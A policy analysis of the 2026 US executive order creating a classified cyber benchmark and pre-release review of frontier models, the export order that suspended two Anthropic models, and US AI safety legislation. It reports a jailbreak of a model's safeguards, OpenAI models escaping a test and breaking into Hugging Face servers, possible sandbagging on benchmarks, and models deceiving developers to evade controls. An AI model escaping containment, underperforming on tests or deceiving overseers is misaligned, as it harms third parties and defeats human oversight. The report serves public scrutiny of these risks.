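Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Officials must also set a threshold score, and any model above it counts as a "covered frontier model". This is the order's only definition of the term, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also scored above the threshold on cyber capabilities.

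The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the director sets the threshold or judges each model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues interpret it as covering individual models in a law firm's guide for clients, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, as do Rosen and O'Brien. The director must consult the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, among others, but is not required to consult anyone from the Commerce Department. Commerce and NIST have a say only in designing the test and the framework, and the order does not mention CAISI.

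The framework lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to what the order calls "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, which will get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. The public may have to wait considerably longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves.

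Another clause provides that nothing in the section shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that agencies cannot use the section as their authority for a licence. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the clause forbids agencies to impose such requirements, but the order expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

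### A model's route through the review

Suppose a company has almost finished a model for writing software and notices that it is also very good at breaking into computer networks. The company plans to offer it to some banks and electricity companies on 1 April and to everyone else later in the spring. The order outlines what happens next, but most of the detail comes from people who attended White House briefings on the framework in August and spoke to journalists.

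The company first asks whether the framework covers its model. It might do this in February, since officials have encouraged companies to bring in models that are close to release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so the company cannot work out the answer for itself. The framework would reportedly not apply if the company intended to publish the weights, even if the model were just as good at hacking.

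The NSA then runs its benchmark. Nobody outside the process knows the tasks, the threshold or how long the test takes. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's score, though its engineers might not if they lack a security clearance.

If the NSA director decides that the model is covered, the company can give the government access from 2 March, 30 days before the planned release to the banks. During this time the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office runs it. The company's employees have limited access, but the reports do not describe the limits. If the engineers cannot work on the model, they will have trouble fixing any problems the testers find.

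It is also unknown what happens if the testers find something alarming. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release and does not require developers to fix anything. Rosen and O'Brien wanted the framework to state how companies should act on the results, but no public information shows whether it does.

The trusted partners get the model on 1 April. The company and the government choose them together, using secret criteria. The government has said the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose customers and officials clear them. If officials objected to a bank, it might never learn that it had been considered. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can qualify.

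The order does not let the government forbid the public release, and the company could have left the process at any stage without a penalty. In practice, though, companies may feel pressure to take part. Levi and colleagues warn clients that companies that stay out could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. After the export order against Anthropic, a company might also want officials on its side before it releases anything.

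### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, which many people in Washington had expected to read. An official told reporters that the government was not going to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

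The next day, officials went over the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies left out of the meeting might not volunteer for a review they know so little about, and that officials who refused to publish the framework were also planning a public event to promote it.

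Smaller developers, especially those that publish their weights, have mixed feelings about being outside the review. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that worry US officials most, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release their weights. The exemption may not last, as The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials were considering adding open models to the framework.

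Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation have criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

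Within days of the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, though CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross about the ban, and Senator Budd's office (2026) published the letter.

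In August Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to explain other reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and that CAISI had taken down documents about its agreements with companies. Khanna (2026) also criticised CAISI for not publishing its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. If the administration imposed the ban to protect national security, it is odd that the ban covers the faults of a rival's products, which CAISI used to publicise. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones.

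### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part, and the process for deciding who gets access to models. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, set up under the same executive order. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The group sued the agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and points out that the government has named no statute as its basis.

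Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to release the records by 30 September, because new models were going through the review every few weeks. In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, told the group by letter that it was withholding all the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

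The letter came with an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details:

| Records | Pages | Description | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | National security; another statute; internal deliberation and legal advice |
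| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the practice came before the written rules. This fits Protect Democracy's allegation that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. The government's only record on the legal authority for the review is the draft order, written three days after Trump cancelled the signing ceremony. The draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the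 executive branch on what the law allows.

The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security ground for withholding information applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. Both positions could be correct, because officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions.

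The other grounds for withholding the framework also look open to challenge. The protection for internal deliberation mainly covers advice and argument before a decision, but the framework is a finished document that officials discussed with outside companies. The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The act does not obviously cover rules the government wrote itself. The case for withholding the 28 messages is stronger because they name companies' customers.

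Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November, and there appears to have been none since.

### The case for a secret test

Classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an article critical of the order. Publishing the benchmark would also make its results less reliable. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to do badly on the known tasks, and a model might do well only because the answers were in its training data.

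The NSA can also draw on knowledge of real attacks that a civilian office without clearances could not see. Companies may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets. That protection needs to be good because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

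These arguments justify hiding the tasks and the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding who can become a trusted partner, what a company agrees to when it takes part, or what happens after a bad result. Hickok compares the review with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria, takes public comment and keeps records that courts or outside experts can later examine. She also notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

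AI companies have sometimes been more open than the government. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy cites this case to argue that safety work depends on prompt disclosure. Researchers trying to prevent another escape cannot find out whether the government tests models for that risk.

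### What the government gained and what the test misses

The order gave the United States its first formal threshold for dangerous hacking ability in AI models, and an agency able to measure that ability with classified knowledge. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI and campaigned against regulating the industry, so he probably would not have created such a review without a security argument, which makes the order a case of enabling. But Mythos could do things that earlier models could not, which may explain both the alarm and the order. Part of the work also predated the order. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, and Frazier and Rozenshtein described the May draft as largely an addition to CAISI's agreements.

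The designation's focus on hacking leaves out other risks. Rosen and O'Brien want it to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as the ability to speed up AI research. CAISI can still test for some of these, but it no longer publishes the results. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security, such as protecting systems from attack. A model would not be covered for deceiving its users, even if it did so often.

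The review can also miss a model that is used only internally. Developers choose whether to submit a model, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. But companies use their most capable models internally first, sometimes for months. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that a model can do damage outside a company before its release. A month before that attack, Rosen and O'Brien had asked the NSA to consider internal models.

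The review is voluntary, so it covers only companies that agree to it. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had agreed. The strongest developers have reasons to cooperate, including access to government business, but a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse.

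The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, focuses on a different weakness, which is that no one is there to catch the NSA's mistakes. Liu objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. These centres already do secret work for the agencies involved and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

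The proposal would keep the benchmark secret while letting someone outside the NSA check it, and the published criteria would give rejected companies a basis for appeal. Its weak point is the centres' independence, because several get much of their funding from the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. They could probably tell the agency that a task was badly designed or a score was wrong. They would find it harder to say publicly that the government had approved a dangerous model or blocked a safe one for political reasons. For that, Congress would need to give an outside body access to the results and the right to report on them.

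## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models already in use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the hacking abilities that had led it to restrict Mythos in the spring.

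### From release to shutdown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before the release. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the launch. Officials had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the new executive order, according to several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). But the officials still had seven weeks to write the review framework, so Anthropic had no finished rules to follow.

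Within days, Amazon told the government that its experts had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable offline within 90 minutes. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". The company's side denies refusing to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic was willing to fix the flaw but not to withdraw Fable in the meantime.

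At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It prohibited the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without an "individually-validated license". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

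### How one letter imposed a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually changes its export controls by publishing a rule. It can also privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau has often sent such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a public rule frequently follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

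Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of those intelligence services using the models or obtaining them through someone else, but he did not explain how the services would use them.

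The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave that finding a factual basis. But it found no precedent for using a danger from particular countries' intelligence services to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

### Whether using a model is an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, if an American chip designer shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to France. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

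The rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees who handle model weights, since the weights are the technology itself. It fits customers much less well, because they send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or the source code. As the Harvard article points out, the bureau said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count as a release. Its deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although experts can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The bureau had also long said that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

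The government could argue in reply that a rival could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, a danger that Anthropic itself has often warned about. It could also argue that an answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something already under control, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the second argument plausible. But it supports a control on dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter covered all use of the models, including a foreign student's request for help with an essay. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from the rest.

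### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not prohibit Americans from using either model, but Anthropic could not reliably tell who was American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the problem goes beyond people who log in directly, because many companies build models into their own software. Suppose a bank in New York has built Fable into a tool for its programmers. Anthropic can see that a request comes from the bank's account, but not which employee sent it. If one of the programmers is a Canadian on a work visa, each answer she receives could be an unlicensed export to Canada. Some requests come from automated agents with no obvious human user.

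The government probably wanted the shutdown, since officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable for all users, including Americans. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that they chose export law because no other statute offered a quick way to stop the model. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency and a threat largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export law cannot prohibit Americans from using an American product at home, but in this case a ban on foreigners had the same effect.

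This explanation fits Fable better than Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use and which had no consumer safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the letter covered both models. But the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

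### How serious the weakness was

Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It conceded that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

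More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter that supported Anthropic and asked the government to lift the restrictions. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's account because it came from the government's side, although the officials are anonymous. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks, but the department has not published one.

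The two sides also applied different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model because it gives an adversary something new and restricting it simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test. The second could cover almost every frontier model, but Hoefer thinks critics dismiss it too easily, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney similarly defends the order, arguing that the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

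That is a good argument for a short pause while experts examine a reported flaw, but a weaker one for this order, because the government left GPT-5.5 on the market and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

The unequal treatment led some observers to suspect retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, publicly celebrated the order. But the Commerce Department issued the order, after first asking for a voluntary withdrawal, and lifted it after 18 days of almost constant talks. Retaliation therefore explains this order less well than it explains the measures of February and March, though the earlier quarrel may have left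 officials less willing to believe Anthropic.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

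Officials had not softened their language about the danger. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic also announced that it was working with the government, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate how dangerous a jailbreak is. The initial group did not include OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Such a scale could have helped on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the reported weakness was serious.

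The order is a case of enabling because the government used a national security power to keep a product off the market and thereby obtained these commitments, which are safety requirements. It is less clear how much the commitments changed in practice. Anthropic already monitored Fable for attacks, kept customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and let the government test its safeguards. The main additions seem to be the duty to report malicious activity and the government's threat to restore the controls. The published accounts give no definition of malicious activity, no deadline for fixing a flaw and no end date for the commitments.

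### Criteria, appeal and equal treatment

No published rule specified which test result would lead to a restriction or what Anthropic had to do to get one lifted. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for those criteria in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. If a court found that the department had to follow that process, the order could have been challenged even if the danger was real.

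Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, and it chose to negotiate. No independent body had to review the department's finding. The known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June and said the shutdown threatened its existence, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. A company with a popular product may give up a strong legal argument because a lawsuit takes longer than a deal.

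The government treated OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, more leniently. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The government had asked it to limit the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly that the process was not "optimal". That request came before launch, whereas Anthropic faced a threat of prosecution after customers had begun to rely on its model.

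The episode also made the review under Executive Order 14409 less voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The bureau applies those tools through private letters, so other developers may change their plans without the government publishing a requirement.

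Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The European Union's AI Act is already closer to this proposal than the order was. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the act publicly sets out when the EU's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model or evaluate it, and lets the office bring in independent experts.

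### The reaction abroad

The order cut off allied governments and companies that had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. In France, politicians from the far right to the far left treated the shutdown as proof that the country depended too much on American technology. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony". A European Commission spokesman said the shutdown showed the need for more technological sovereignty. In India, Kohli (2026) drew the same conclusion in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*.

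RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the order as part of a wider securitisation of access to AI, in which a small group of officials and companies decides who may use a model, on terms nobody else can see. It expects foreign governments to respond by building their own models or relying on open ones. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission had proposed a package of laws to support European AI. The order gave supporters of the package a vivid example, but it did not cause the proposal, because Brussels could not have drafted the laws in a few days.

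Christakis defends the United States against the charge that it aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and he thinks the order singled out foreigners only because export law does. He sees some irony in the outrage because European governments have long argued that the state should step in when an AI model's safeguards fail. He is much more critical of the secrecy, the reported 90-minute deadline and the failure to warn allies. Sorting people by nationality was also a poor way to reduce the danger, because the order itself restricted a French engineer defending a hospital but not an American criminal. A former US official made a similar complaint, calling it "absurd" to let China buy advanced AI chips while stopping Canadians from using a model inside the United States.

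The order could also work against its own purpose. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American rules on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives. In AI, many of the alternatives are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. A government that runs such a model on its own computers does not need to worry that Washington will switch it off. Reinsch does not argue for leaving American models uncontrolled, because he expects some exports to reach China and Russia however carefully sellers check their customers.

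## The race with China in the debate over US safety laws

The Commerce Department turned to export law in June 2026 partly because Congress had never passed a law on the safety of frontier models. State legislators had been trying to write such laws since 2024. Companies and federal officials often replied that binding rules would help China win.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds this argument as early as 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The fight over AI safety laws suggests that invoking China is not always enough.

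### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits before release. It would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

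Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, however people used them. He did not cite China as a reason for his veto. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. Lobbying may still have influenced him, but the companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to oppose audits and liability. The veto is therefore weak evidence that arguments about China crowded out safety regulation, even though California lost a strong safety requirement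 after a campaign that invoked China.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators moved towards transparency and away from liability in later bills, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

### Company submissions and the proposed ban on state laws

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers to report safety test results to the government. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". China has binding rules of its own on releasing models. The Republican platform had also promised the revocation six months earlier, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day it happened, so the model was a justification after the fact.

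The White House then asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports, while Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal, including those for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI also asked for relief from state laws it considered burdensome, arguing that they would benefit China. Regardless of China's actions, OpenAI had commercial reasons to want all of these changes.

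The finished plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, called for fewer regulatory barriers and discouraged state regulation, which matches much of what the companies wanted. Their influence on it is hard to judge because officials such as Sacks already agreed with them.

Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws directly. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects some of the arguments politicians and lobbyists made at the time. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. Advertisements for the moratorium warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

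Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so Cruz's committee rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The full Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz eventually voting for removal. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, also voted to remove it, although he had warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere".

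In securitisation theory's terms, the audience largely accepted the threat but refused the exceptional measure, the moratorium. If it had passed, the moratorium would have been a very clear case of crowding out, because its supporters offered no federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

### The order of December 2025 and the states' response

Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and financial pressure.

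In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws against fraud or to protect children. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the White House also told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body. Together, these proposals would have left nobody with a clear mandate to write safety rules for developers.

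States still passed their own safety laws. Newsom had signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. Both laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

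These laws require much less than SB 1047 did, because they rely on disclosure instead of a ban on releasing dangerous models. Leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the requirement was easy to accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such plans despite the federal government's hostility to state rules. States legislated despite the race argument, though it may have helped weaken their laws.

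### From the Great American AI Act to three rival bills

The US administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws.

In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. In return, the bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year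 preemption of state laws* (2026).

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than state laws did, because it did not require actual harm. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. This omission supports Bullock's concern, because a national law could have removed a useful state duty while adding others. Some Republicans, including Chip Roy of Texas, also objected to the override.

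Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says the July version would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version, released in November, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

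Two more bills followed. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
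|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
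| New liability to third parties | None reported | None reported | For harm from a model's unintended actions |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues consider this close to what the Trump administration already does in practice. The SAFE AI Act would go further in one important respect by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. The review under Executive Order 14409 can miss models that companies use internally.

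It is not obvious who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the question in a critique of OpenAI's 2026 proposals for federal law. OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules a year earlier, and now wanted evaluations for severe risks and outside audits. The institute argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. This is a serious problem for the SAFE AI Act, which depends on government evaluators.

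The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would help people harmed by a model, who get nothing from the fines that companies pay the government for breaking reporting rules. For example, a company in the position of Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's escaped models broke into in July, could presumably claim its losses from the developer.

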